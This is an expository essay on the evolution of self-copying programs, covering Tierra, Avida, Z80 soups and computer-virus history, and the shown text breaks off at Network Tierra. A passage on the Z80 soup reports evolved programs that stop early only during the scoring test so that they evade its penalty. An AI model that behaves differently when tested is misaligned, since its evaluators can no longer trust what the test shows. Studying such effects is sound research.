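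Let s be the superior program's fitness divided by that of its rivals. For each copy that a rival leaves, the superior program leaves s copies, of which s(1 − u)^L are exact. Assume that any error turns a superior program into an ordinary rival, and that errors never turn a rival into a superior program. The superior program then persists only if

s(1 − u)^L > 1.

The error rate at which the two sides are equal is the error threshold. Ray's first Tierra program had 80 instructions. If a program of that length has twice the fitness of its rivals, the outcome depends on u as follows:

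- At u = 0.001, 92% of copies are exact, and 2 × 0.999^80 is about 1.85. The program persists, and its share of the population settles at about 85%.
- At u = 0.01, only 45% of copies are exact, and 2 × 0.99^80 is about 0.90. Once the program is rare, its share falls by about a tenth every generation until it disappears.

The threshold error rate is about u = 0.0086, or one error in 116 instructions. For small error rates, the longest program that can persist has roughly ln(s)/u instructions, where s is its fitness relative to its rivals. At u = 0.001, the limit is about 690 instructions for a program twice as fit as its rivals and about 1,390 for one four times as fit. Greater copying accuracy raises the limit more than greater fitness does, since cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a program ten times as long.

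Neutral mutations raise the threshold. If a third of all errors are harmless and the altered programs are just as robust as the original, the effective error rate is two thirds of u. At u = 0.01, the product then rises from 0.90 to 1.17, so the superior type persists, although its members no longer have identical code.

In a very brittle language, most mutants cannot reproduce, so they cannot displace the original. The population may still go extinct, which Bull and colleagues distinguish from an error catastrophe, in which less fit but more robust rivals take over. Extinction depends on the absolute number of working copies. If each program makes two copies a generation and every error is fatal, an error rate of 0.01 leaves about 0.9 working copies per program, and the population dies out.

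The position of the threshold also depends on how errors affect fitness. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* criticises the usual model for leaving out lethal mutations. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* replies that a threshold can exist even when they are included.

A brittle program can therefore survive if it copies itself accurately enough. At u = 0.001, 92% of our 80-instruction program's copies are exact, so at least that many work even if every error is fatal. Brittleness is a problem mainly because so few of the altered copies are improvements. The redcode programs in Avida did not die out, but they produced almost no variants that selection could favour.

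### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a slower program can beat a faster one if its mutants are more likely to work. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) illustrates this with two strains. In strain A, one mutation in ten is harmless and the others are fatal. In strain B, two in ten are harmless. If half of all copies contain a mutation, 55% of A's copies work and 60% of B's do. If nearly all copies contain one, close to 10% of A's copies work and close to 20% of B's do.

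If A makes copies 1.5 times as fast as B, A still wins when half of the copies are mutants, by 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.83 to 0.60. When nearly all of the copies are mutants, B wins by 0.20 to 0.15. Biologists call this second result "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as a landscape, where height is fitness and a small change to a program is a short step. A sits on a high, narrow peak and B on a lower, flatter one.

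An experiment in Avida tested the prediction. The researchers took 40 evolved strains and let each evolve for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, in a separate run, at four times that rate. They then picked the 12 pairs in which the low-rate strain had gained the largest lead in copying speed. Without mutations, the low-rate strain copied itself at least 50% faster than the high-rate strain in every pair, and more than ten times as fast in two.

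The team made the two strains of each pair compete directly at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain won at low rates in all 12 pairs, and the slower strain drove it to extinction at high rates. In one pair that Wilke and Adami describe, the advantage switched at about 1.25 mutations per copy.

The researchers chose the pairs with the biggest differences in speed, so the results don't show how often such reversals would happen in an ordinary population. They do show that robustness can outweigh even a large advantage in speed. They also complicate the idea of fitness, because when many of a program's offspring cannot reproduce, the growth of the whole group of related variants predicts the winner, while the number of offspring from a single program does not.

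Wilke and Adami did not know exactly how the slower programs had become robust. Extra unused code was not necessary, because programs of fixed length also became more robust, though this usually made them slower.

### Changes in appearance and changes in function

Iliopoulos and colleagues distinguish functional variation from "cryptic" variation, which changes only how the code looks, such as by renaming a variable. Computer viruses that alter their appearance with every copy can produce thousands of different files that all do the same thing.

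Swapping two steps in a sorting program may change the order in which it works but not the sorted list. A change in what the program prints is functional in a wider sense, but it may not affect fitness either. The twelve sorting programs with altered spacing would be as good as the original for a person reading the list, but they might be useless to another program that expects a fixed layout. Whether a functional difference affects fitness therefore depends on what the program interacts with.

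Viruses that behave identically can still differ in fitness. If security software recognises a file by its exact bytes, a variant with different bytes may survive where the original does not. Selection can then favour the new appearance as long as later copies inherit it, which they cannot do if each copy gets a fresh random appearance. Iliopoulos and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that viruses cannot differ in fitness without functional variation. They are right on the more important point, that selection on appearance alone cannot give a program new abilities.

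### Edits made on purpose

Biologists call mutations random when they occur regardless of whether they would be useful. Most changes to ordinary software are not random in this sense. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and new versions usually come from edits that programmers, or increasingly language models, make to fix or improve something. Such edits often fail, but they are far more likely than random changes to leave a working program.

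Deliberate edits can also make several changes at once. To rename a function, a programmer has to change its definition and every line that uses it. A program with only some of these changes may not run, so a lineage that changes one line at a time could not get through the intermediate steps. A programmer could also rewrite one of Avida's eight-instruction replicators as a member of the other class, which single substitutions cannot do if the program has to work after each one. Brittleness is therefore a much weaker objection to the evolution of software that people or language models edit.

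It is less clear whether the result is still Darwinian. On one view, the source of the changes doesn't matter. Lewontin's principles don't require random variation, and neither does the similar list by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Ofria and Wilke quote. If a programmer writes ten versions of a program and those that spread best make up more of the next generation, all of these conditions can hold.

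The opposing view is that natural selection is meant to explain how useful features arise without foresight. If a programmer works out a better design and writes it into every copy, the programmer's understanding explains the improvement, and selection adds little to that explanation. Boudry and Friederich's argument that intelligent direction makes evolution less Darwinian supports this view.

The Price equation helps to separate the effect of selection from the effect of changes made to the copies themselves. Suppose four programs each contact ten machines and leave one copy, and a programmer sets every copy to contact eleven. The average number of machines contacted rises by one. The selection term is zero because all four programs left the same number of copies, so the whole increase comes from the term for differences between copies and their sources.

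Suppose the programmer is only guessing and sets two copies to eleven and two to nine, so the average stays at ten. If the two programs set to eleven then leave three exact copies in total, and the two set to nine leave one, the average rises to 10.5. This time the whole improvement comes from selection, even though a person wrote every variant.

A process with directed edits can therefore still be Darwinian, but selection may explain very little of its outcome. How much selection explains depends on how often the editor correctly predicts which changes will work, and on how much success in spreading shaped the surviving versions. Writing the variants is also distinct from choosing among them. A programmer may release several versions without controlling which one spreads. A breeder may choose every parent but rely entirely on random mutations for new variants.

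## Competition among programs for memory and processor time

Selection can occur without scarcity, as Lewontin's two bacterial strains show, but with unlimited room the slower programs keep multiplying and only their share of the population shrinks. In a computer with room for a thousand programs, a version disappears when its share falls below one in a thousand. Once the memory is full, every new copy also needs space that another program occupies. A program can then gain by taking space or processor time from its neighbours, as well as by copying itself more efficiently. What evolves depends heavily on what the system allows programs to do to one another.

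### Core War and Coreworld

In the computer game Core War, published in 1984, two programs written in redcode share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses and take turns executing one instruction each. Either program can write to any address, and a program loses when the computer cannot execute its next instruction. A program named Dwarf writes a zero, which does not count as an instruction, to every fifth address. Another, named Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address, where the computer executes it again, so it moves through the memory overwriting whatever is there. If Imp runs through Dwarf, Dwarf's jump instruction usually leads back to a copy of Imp, and both programs then run as Imps.

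Copying in Core War is exact, so no new programs arise during a game. In Coreworld, Rasmussen's redcode world, the faulty copying instruction did produce new programs, but all the self-copying programs soon disappeared. Ofria and Wilke call this a collapse into a "nonliving state". In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) describe what the programs left behind more favourably.

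Their memory had 3,584 addresses, each with a limited allowance of processing that refilled at a fixed rate. The team often started it with a replicator of eight instructions. Mutations broke more and more of its copies, some of which became loops that wrote a single instruction over and over. In one run, 2,859 of the addresses eventually held the same comparison instruction. In others, much of the memory filled with a mixture of two instructions, MOV and SPL. MOV copies an instruction to another address, and in this mixture it usually copied another MOV or an SPL. SPL starts an extra point of execution nearby, which keeps the surrounding instructions running. The team described the mixture as a cooperative program. It withstood mutations that destroyed every program they had written by hand.

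Both accounts can be right, because the mixture lasted but did not consist of individuals with parents and offspring. It changed everything it touched as it spread, and the team found it hard to tell an organism from its environment or from another organism. Only single instructions in this memory had copies that anyone could count, and they are too simple to accumulate inherited improvements.

### Owned memory, time slices and a queue for removal

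Ray's Tierra gives each program a protected block of memory. According to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a program can write only to its own block and to one more block, which it requests for its offspring. The parent loses the right to write to that second block when the offspring splits off. Other programs can read and execute the code in a block but cannot alter it.

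The memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the system runs the processors in turn, for a short time each. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up as the system removes older ones. A program also moves up a place when it executes an instruction that fails, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error. The system therefore tends to remove old and error-prone programs first. Removal frees a program's memory for others but leaves its code there until another program overwrites it.

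The system also introduces errors by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and a random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions that they execute.

Ray (1996) writes in *Tierra* that the ability to replicate is the only clearly defined fitness criterion the system imposes. However, the rule for dividing processor time still influences which programs replicate best. The original program has 80 instructions and needs 839 processor steps to make its first copy. The shortest program that evolved in Ray's experiments has 22 instructions and needs 146 steps. If every program gets equal slices of processor time, the short program copies itself 5.7 times as fast. If slices are proportional to program length, the long program gets 80 steps for every 22 that the short one gets, and the short program copies itself only about 1.6 times as fast. Ray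 could make the system favour short programs, favour long ones or treat them alike by changing how slice size depends on program length.

### Parasites, hosts and cheaters

Ray started each run with a single copy of the 80-instruction program. After about 400,000 steps, its roughly 375 descendants had filled the available memory. Mutants of the same length appeared first, followed by programs of other lengths. Bit flips can change a program's length indirectly, because a program calculates its length by finding the templates that mark its beginning and end, and a mutation in a template can make it miscalculate.

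Small savings in length made little difference. When programs competed directly under rules that favoured short ones, a program with 79 instructions and one with 80 coexisted indefinitely, but a program with 93 lost to the one with 79 within about six million steps.

A much shorter program, with 45 instructions, reproduced in a different way. The original program marks its beginning with the template 1111, its copying procedure with 1100 and its end with 1110. The short program can arise from it through a single mutation:

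1. A flipped bit changes the template 1100 into 1110, so the mark for the copying procedure now looks like the mark for the end.
2. When the mutant measures itself, it stops at the false end mark and gets a length of 45. It requests a block of that size and puts only its first 45 instructions there.
3. The offspring can measure itself and request memory, but it has no copying procedure. When it calls the procedure, the computer finds no matching template inside it and searches the neighbouring memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away.
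4. If there is an 80-instruction program within that distance, the search finds its copying procedure, and the short program's processor executes it. The procedure copies whichever block the processor's registers point to. They point to the short program, so the result is another short program.

Ray called the short program a parasite and the program that supplies the procedure its host. The copying uses the parasite's own processor time, so the host loses nothing directly, but the two compete for memory. The parasite has about half as much code to copy, which gives it an advantage while hosts are common.

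That advantage disappears as the parasites spread. Suppose a dozen other programs are within a parasite's search distance. If half of all programs are hosts, nearly every parasite has one nearby. If only one program in twenty is a host, more than half of the parasites have none and cannot reproduce. Their failed calls also count as errors, which move them up the queue for removal. The hosts then recover, followed by the parasites. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in repeating cycles, like those of predators and prey. The parasite's fitness depends on how common its hosts are, rather than being fixed as in the earlier formula for the spread of a variant. A variant can therefore spread quickly while it is rare without ever taking over.

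Some programs with 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. In freely evolving runs, programs of this length dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions did spread. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite by a single event, in which seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length against a resistant host, and none could invade.

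Other hosts exploited the parasites. Ray describes one of these "hyper-parasites", which had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the original. Its copying procedure continues into the hyper-parasite's own reproductive loop instead of returning control to the program that called it. The loop loads the processor's registers with the hyper-parasite's address and length, so from then on the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

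After the parasites disappeared, the surviving programs were closely related, and programs with 61 instructions that could reproduce only in groups took over. To return to its beginning, such a program jumps to a template at the end of a program. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands on that neighbour's last instructions, and execution continues into the first program's beginning. Without such a neighbour, the jump fails. This arrangement let the programs use shorter templates, and they were 24% shorter than the original program. Then programs with 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters, appeared between the cooperating neighbours and captured the processors as control passed from one to the next.

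This sequence took about a billion processor steps. Ray had written rules for memory, time and removal, but none for parasitism, resistance or cooperation. His rules made all three possible because memory protection kept programs intact while still letting them read and use one another's code.

Parasites may also have preserved variety. Ray ran a community of hosts of twenty different lengths with mutation switched off, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million steps. When the community also included the 45-instruction parasite, sixteen remained, counting the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it fits the cycles described above, since a parasite that depends on common hosts does less harm to rarer ones.

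### Rewards for computation in Avida

Programs in Tierra compete only at copying. In 1992 Adami began giving Tierra programs extra processor time when they output the sum of two numbers they had received. The following year he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began developing Avida. Each Avida program has its own processor and memory, so in the standard set-up it cannot run a neighbour's copying code as Tierra's parasites do. Avida programs compete for a place in the population and for a share of processor time.

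In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used the rewards to study how a complicated ability can evolve. Each population occupied a grid with 3,600 places. When a program reproduced, its offspring went into one of the eight neighbouring places or the parent's own, and the previous occupant died. The starting program could copy itself but could not compute anything. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

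Programs received strings of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and earned a reward if they output the correct result of a logic function. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they agree. For 1100 and 1010 the answer is 1001. The language has only one logic instruction, `nand`, which writes a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build the other functions by combining it with instructions that move data around, and EQU needs at least five uses of `nand`. Each function multiplied a program's processor time by a factor that rose with its difficulty:

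| Factor | Functions |
|---|---|
| 2 | NOT, NAND |
| 4 | AND, OR-NOT |
| 8 | OR, AND-NOT |
| 16 | NOR, XOR |
| 32 | EQU |

A program earned each reward only once, but the rewards multiplied together. A program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million (2^25) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none. A new function could therefore spread even if it made copying considerably less efficient.

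After about 16,000 generations, measured at the starting program's speed, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. The team then ran another 50 populations in which EQU earned its reward but the simpler functions earned nothing. None evolved EQU, although they tried more different programs on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first 50.

No particular simpler function was necessary. In another experiment, the researchers withheld the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in every possible combination. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under each combination. Its evolution depended on enough simpler functions being rewarded. Their code provided parts for EQU, and selection kept those parts in the population until a mutation combined them.

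In one population, the first program to perform EQU was 111 steps from the original, counting only generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. It had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The last mutation changed a single instruction, and it produced EQU only because the other necessary instructions were already in place.

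Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3%, but the one immediately before EQU appeared disabled the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the program that had just acquired EQU, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation in the step before.

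Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain why that is possible and why it should be rare elsewhere. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ1 and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Selection removes it after about 1/s generations. A second mutation, which arises at rate μ2 and makes the pair beneficial, has to occur within that time. Such pairs therefore arise at a rate of about

μ1μ2 / s.

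In this experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing into one of 25 others, so any particular change had a 0.0001 chance. If the first of two changes halves fitness, a particular pair arises about twice in 100 million copies. A run of 3,600 programs over roughly 16,000 generations produces about 57 million copies, so each such pair should occur about once per run. If the mutation rate were a thousand times lower, it would occur once in a million runs. Barton and Zuidema conclude that evolution through a harmful first change would be unlikely in most real organisms, although they mention examples, such as paired changes in RNA molecules.

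Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They answered that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This defends the experiment well as a test of the theory, but it does not settle how far a scheme of rewards amounts to breeding.

In these runs the inputs were unlimited, so any number of programs could earn the same reward. The science writer Zimmer (2005) reports that the Avida team also ran a version with scarce inputs. They split the inputs into separate supplies, each usable for only one kind of operation, and the reward from a supply fell as more programs drew on it. With a very small or a very large supply, one type of program took over. At intermediate levels, three or four types coexisted, each specialising in one or a few operations. As with Tierra's parasites,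 a type did worse as it became more common, which allowed the others to persist.

Ofria then repeated the EQU experiment with limited inputs. Every population evolved EQU, taking about a fifth as long as before. Ofria suspected that several types evolving side by side had more chances of finding EQU than a single type.

### Replicators that solve problems

Tierra and Avida each started with a human-written replicator, but *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) started with random bytes, so the programs had to acquire copying and problem-solving together. The researchers filled a grid with 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, in the machine language of the Z80 processor. They divided the grid into 32 niches and assigned each niche a polynomial for its programs to compute, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder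 polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

Before a program could interact with another, the system tested it on three numbers between 0 and 15. A program that gave three correct answers was almost certain to interact, though a long running time slightly reduced its chance. One that failed had a 30% chance. The interaction worked as in the BFF soups. Passing the test gave a program more opportunities to copy itself but did not copy it, so a program that could copy itself would soon replace a correct one that could not.

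Replicators took over from the random bytes, as in the earlier soups, and eventually the same programs also solved tasks. At first, though, their spread reduced the number of tasks solved. The first successful kind used pairs of instructions, with each pair copying two bytes of the program into its partner. Copying all 32 bytes took sixteen pairs, which left no room for any other code. More compact replicators that used a block-copy instruction, LDIR, later displaced this kind, as in the earlier Z80 soups. Setting up and running LDIR took only four bytes, so the other 28 could hold code for the task.

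The tasks sped up this change, but the compact replicators still took over, more slowly, when the researchers removed the test. They were more robust because a random mutation is likely to miss the few bytes that do the copying, whereas every byte matters in the bulky replicator.

The team also disabled LDIR and similar instructions, except for one that copies a single byte. Replicators then evolved a loop around that instruction. This more complicated design consistently displaced the bulky one when there were tasks, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

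As a side effect of the penalty on running time, many programs evolved an instruction to stop as soon as they had computed the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs stopped early only during the test. The processor held the test number in a register that was set to zero during interactions, and these programs stopped only if the register was not zero. This reduced their penalty in the test but let them keep running during interactions, when they had to copy themselves.

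Solving the harder polynomials depended on movement between niches. In the standard runs, 5% of pairings matched a program with a partner from anywhere in the population. When the researchers prevented this, the programs solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials such as 2n. When the researchers raised the share to half, the programs also did worse on the harder tasks. The size of the niches did not explain these results. The team gave single tasks to isolated populations as large as all 32 niches together, and these solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks. Giving partial credit for nearly right answers did not help either.

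Migration helped because a program from an easier niche could serve as a starting point in a harder one. A program that computes n² + n already has a working loop, which a few changes might adapt to another polynomial. The researchers traced which niches had supplied the ancestors of successful programs and used a common route to build a training sequence of 2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, and finally polynomials with n³. Populations that followed this sequence did markedly better on the harder tasks than populations that followed the order that seems simplest to a person, from n to n² to n³. As in Avida, complicated abilities evolved from simpler ones that were already useful, but here the simpler ones were useful in different niches.

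The population solved more of the hard tasks when the system copied the programs, exactly and without using any of the 32 bytes, than when the programs had to copy themselves. But self-copying programs evolved the same solutions by a greater variety of routes, even after the team adjusted the mutation rates.

### Simulation or instance

A sceptic might reply that this is only a simulation and that nothing evolves in it, just as nothing gets wet in a computer model of the weather.

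Some biological models of evolution don't copy anything. A geneticist can store the share of each variant as a number and update it with a formula, using fitnesses chosen in advance. Ofria and Wilke point out that these models usually contain the same assumptions as the theory behind them, so researchers can use them to check the theory's calculations but not to test its basic assumptions.

Tierra and Avida simulate processors, but the programs running on them actually copy themselves. Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, told Zimmer that Avida "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." When a program copies itself, it puts a second sequence of instructions in the computer's memory, taking up space that another program could have used. The fitness of a mutation depends on what the altered program does when it runs, not on a value someone entered.

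In a letter in Discover's *The very model of evolution?* (2005), a reader objects that Avida matches the researchers' concept of evolution rather than living things, and that organisms need a metabolism before they can reproduce. Like Ayala's worry, this objection concerns what we can learn about living nature from the programs, not whether the programs evolve. Barton and Zuidema also ask what biologists can learn from such programs, and complain that research on them too often ignores established theory.

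The more serious limitation is that researchers built these environments to make evolution possible. Ray gave Tierra protected memory, a language that tolerates mutations and a steady supply of errors. Ordinary computers have few of these features, so success in Tierra or Avida is weak evidence that programs would evolve elsewhere. Programs can still evolve under conditions that someone arranged, as bacteria do in a laboratory flask.

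### Whether novelty runs out

Ray wanted evolution in Tierra to continue without limit. His model was the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of many new kinds of animals, which he dated to about 600 million years ago. He expected programs to keep creating opportunities for one another, since others could exploit each new kind of program or would need to resist it. The parasites and their successors were an encouraging start, but Ray acknowledged that the results fell far short of the Cambrian explosion.

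When the rules favoured short programs, the programs in every run eventually stopped getting shorter. The shortest limit was 22 instructions, and other runs stopped at 27 or 30. This is partly because a program that only copies itself cannot become much shorter than copying requires. But in the runs that stopped at 27 or 30, shorter programs were still possible, and the population could not easily reach them through small changes.

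Programs also improved in ways other than shrinking. After fifteen billion steps in one run, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one. Programmers call this unrolling the loop, and it saves time because the program checks less often whether it has finished. The original program took ten steps to copy each instruction, and the new one took six, even though it spent some of those steps on a separate trick that doubled its share of processor time.

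When program length did not affect the allocation of processor time, lengths stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within a million or two steps. The dominant lengths kept changing but never settled outside this range in runs of up to 2.86 billion steps. In one run that favoured long programs, lengths passed 23,000 instructions, though a longer program does not necessarily do anything new.

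Rasmussen and colleagues also denied that their system was truly open-ended, because it got stuck after three major changes. Ofria and Wilke, by contrast, call evolution in Avida open-ended because its solutions are unpredictable and separate populations find different ones. This is a weaker sense of the term, since populations could keep finding new ways to compute the same nine functions without ever being rewarded for a tenth. In the population whose history Lenski and colleagues traced, the winning lineage performed all nine from step 306 of 344, and no further function would have been rewarded.

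Some of these limits come from the environment rather than from selection itself. The Z80 programs' 32-byte length limits what they can do, but when the researchers doubled the number of niches to 64, programs of the same length evolved that could compute sixth-degree polynomials. Lewontin's conditions do not require a population to keep producing novelty, so one that has run out of improvements can still be Darwinian. But its past success is a poor guide to what it will produce next unless its surroundings change. Ray later ran Tierra across a network of real computers in search of a richer environment.

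## Self-copying programs on real networks

Computer viruses and worms were copying themselves between ordinary computers years before Ray connected Tierra to a network. A virus inserts its code into other programs and runs when they run. A worm is a separate program that travels between machines over a network. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, dates the first viruses to about 1980. Brain, the first significant virus for PCs running the MS-DOS operating system, appeared in January 1986, and seven years later there were several thousand viruses.

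Self-copying programs such as computer viruses look like good candidates for evolution outside the laboratory. They exist in many variants, and some compete directly, as when the DenZuk virus searched for copies of another virus, Brain, and overwrote them. Security software removes the variants it recognises and misses others. This is natural selection rather than breeding, because the defenders want to remove every variant. Viruses are also not simulations. Ackley (2000) points out that a virus is as real as the files it infects, and that in 1999 the Melissa virus reached more than 80,000 computers in under two weeks. Yet Ray and the computer scientist Eugene Spafford denied that viruses evolve.

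### The case against virus evolution

Part of the disagreement is about what a virus is. Fred Cohen, who formally defined the term in 1983, included any program that can reproduce itself. Spafford objects that this definition covers compilers, which translate source code into machine code, and text editors. Cohen thought self-copying programs could be useful. According to *Is There a Case for Viruses*, his book *It's Alive* describes releasing "live programs" into networks to distribute software and delete old files. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite the same book as an early hint that viruses might evolve without human help. The definition does not settle whether viruses evolve this way, because Lewontin's conditions apply to any copied program.

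Spafford also objects that the computer, rather than the virus, does the copying. This may be a reason to deny that viruses are alive, but a population can evolve even if the copying machinery is outside its members, as explained earlier.

A more serious objection is that new variants may come from people. Some viruses for the IBM PC had more than a dozen known variants, which differed by anything from two or three instructions to major changes in how they spread. Spafford attributes all of them to programmers, who wanted to avoid detection or cause different kinds of damage. In one known case, two strains of a Macintosh virus combined into new forms, but most of these could not reproduce. Selection can still act on variants that people write, but if Spafford is right, a virus stops changing when people stop working on it.

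Spafford accepts that someone could design a virus to evolve, but expects it to be larger than most of the programs it would infect, and probably larger than the operating system. This assumes that the virus would have to contain code for its own evolution. Tierra's first program had only 80 instructions and no such code. The system introduced the errors, and competition for memory determined which programs survived. An ordinary virus could also do without such code if something occasionally damaged its copies.

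Ray objected that machine code is too brittle to survive such damage. But *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray 1995) also gives the danger of evolving viruses as the most urgent reason for keeping digital organisms on a simulated computer. If they ran directly on real machines, natural selection might produce programs that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Ray acknowledged that brittleness might make this precaution unnecessary.

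### Why a new appearance is not a new function

Spafford takes evolution to mean a change in function or attributes. This excludes the changes in polymorphic viruses, which look different in every copy but always do the same thing.

Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares the disguises to silent mutations, which alter an organism's DNA without affecting its fitness. One disguise is generally no better than another. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that a defence that recognises the virus by its behaviour catches all the disguised copies equally. However, the part of the virus that creates the disguises does affect fitness, and copies inherit it, so a virus with this part may outcompete one without it.

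The same reasoning applies to malicious software that uses a language model to rewrite its code. If the new code does the same things as the old, the rewriting is only another disguise. If it does something different, the change can contribute to evolution only if later copies inherit it. A program that has the model rewrite the same original for every copy would not accumulate improvements, however capable the model was.

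### Variants that nobody wrote

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami describe several cases in which accidents produced working viruses. In one, random corruption altered a virus from the CIH family of Windows viruses. The virus could copy itself without the damaged code, so the altered version continued to spread, and most scanners failed to detect it.

Another case involved macros, which are small programs stored inside documents. A fault in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted macro viruses and created thousands of variants. Many kept working because the original viruses contained instructions to continue after an error. A corrupted virus could reproduce as long as the one command that copied it was intact. Tierra tolerates mutations in a similar way.

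These cases contradict Spafford's claim that programmers are the only source of change, although it may have been true of the viruses known in 1994, before macro viruses became widespread. They are less of a problem for Ray's objection, because macro viruses are not written in machine code and the change to CIH missed the parts that mattered. Iliopoulos and colleagues agree that random changes to machine code would almost never produce a new ability. They also don't report how many of the corrupted viruses stopped working, so it is unclear how robust macro viruses were.

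Mutation and inheritance clearly occurred, since nobody intended the changes and the altered viruses passed them on. The evidence for selection is a little less direct, because Iliopoulos and colleagues do not compare how many copies the old and new versions left. But if scanners remove the original and miss the variant, the variant will almost certainly leave more copies. In the CIH case, the relevant difference was in the virus's appearance. Later copies inherited this difference, unlike a polymorphic virus's disguise, so selection could favour it.

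Other accidents combined whole programs. The Pinfi virus infected worms, which then carried it to places it would not otherwise have reached. Security products did not always recognise the infected worms. Macro viruses that infected the same document sometimes merged their code. Such combinations can add a working ability in a single step, which a random change to a few bytes is very unlikely to do. If an infected worm copies its infected file, its offspring inherit the combination.

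Self-copying programs on real networks have not shown cumulative adaptation, in which each change builds on earlier ones. The Avida lineage described earlier took 111 steps to reach its most difficult function, while the accidental changes in viruses were isolated events. Iliopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from a hint and some failed attempts, self-evolving malware "has yet to appear".

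Iliopoulos and colleagues nevertheless thought that computer viruses could feasibly evolve and would have enough time to do so. They estimate that viruses could go through about 31,500 generations in a few weeks, or 22 days at one generation a minute. Bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about that many generations.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a successful virus soon runs out of machines to infect. If every copy infects ten new machines, the virus reaches 100,000 machines in five generations. Many viruses also mark the programs they infect and leave marked programs alone, so an improved variant cannot easily replace its ancestor. In Avida, by contrast, newborn programs replaced existing ones, so a full population could keep evolving. Security software clears some infected machines, but those machines may then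 be protected against close relatives of the variant it removed.

Selection would not necessarily make viruses more harmful. A virus's destructive part is usually separate from the part that copies it. Corruption that disabled only the destructive part would leave the virus able to spread, and might help it go unnoticed. Iliopoulos and colleagues think evolution might mostly produce harmless forms.

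### Malware history as ecological succession

Smith looked for a larger pattern in the history of malware, or malicious software, using data mainly from the security company Symantec on 8,530 families and major variants first detected between 1986 and 2013. Smith sorted them into four types and calculated each type's share of new threats in each quarter.

| Type | How it spreads | Rise and decline |
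|---|---|---|
| Virus | Infects files and disks | Dominant until about 1996, then declined as floppy disks went out of use |
| Macro virus | Copies itself through documents | Appeared in 1996 and had disappeared as a major threat by 2006, after Microsoft restricted automatic macros |
| Worm | Copies itself across networks | Appeared in 1998 and declined from 2007–2008, as companies fixed the flaws it relied on |
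| Trojan | Relies on users' activities and does not copy itself | Appeared in 1989 and accounted for 87% of the malware Symantec detected in 2013 |

Smith measured diversity with a formula from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of each type, and the sum covers all four. D is 4 if the types are equally common and 1 if there is only one type. It peaked between 2000 and 2002, when the shares were roughly equal, and had fallen back to its 1997 level by the end of the period.

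Smith compares this history to ecological succession, in which the mix of species in a place changes over time. Outside disturbances can cause succession, as can changes that earlier species make to their surroundings. After nuclear tests destroyed most of the plants on two Pacific atolls, for example, shrubs returned within two years. In malware, the end of the floppy disk was an outside disturbance. Worms helped cause their own decline, because large outbreaks led companies to fix the flaws that the worms had exploited.

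The comparison describes the rise and fall of the four types well, but succession can happen without evolution, as when trees replace shrubs they did not descend from. Smith's counts also measure how many new kinds of malware appeared, rather than how many copies each kind left. A type could therefore have a large share because many people were writing it, even if each version spread poorly.

Smith says that people had designed all of the new variants found so far. The accidental variants of CIH and the Word viruses are exceptions, but the claim is probably right for most of the families and major variants in the data. Malware writers saw which methods worked and which had stopped working, and wrote new programs accordingly. Selection may have determined which of these programs lasted, but the improvements depended on people's understanding of why earlier ones had succeeded or failed. Smith's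 data cannot separate the effects of selection from those of human design.

The most successful type in 2013, the Trojan, does not copy itself. Smith warns that the label "Trojan" may be too broad, but the result suggests that self-copying is no great advantage when people are willing to distribute the programs. A population of Trojans could still evolve, though people would control much more of its reproduction.

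### Network Tierra

Network Tierra was an attempt to produce cumulative evolution on real networks without programmers supplying the improvements. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (March 1995), Ray planned to let digital organisms evolve freely across many connected computers. He hoped this would produce a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, which the original Tierra had failed to do.

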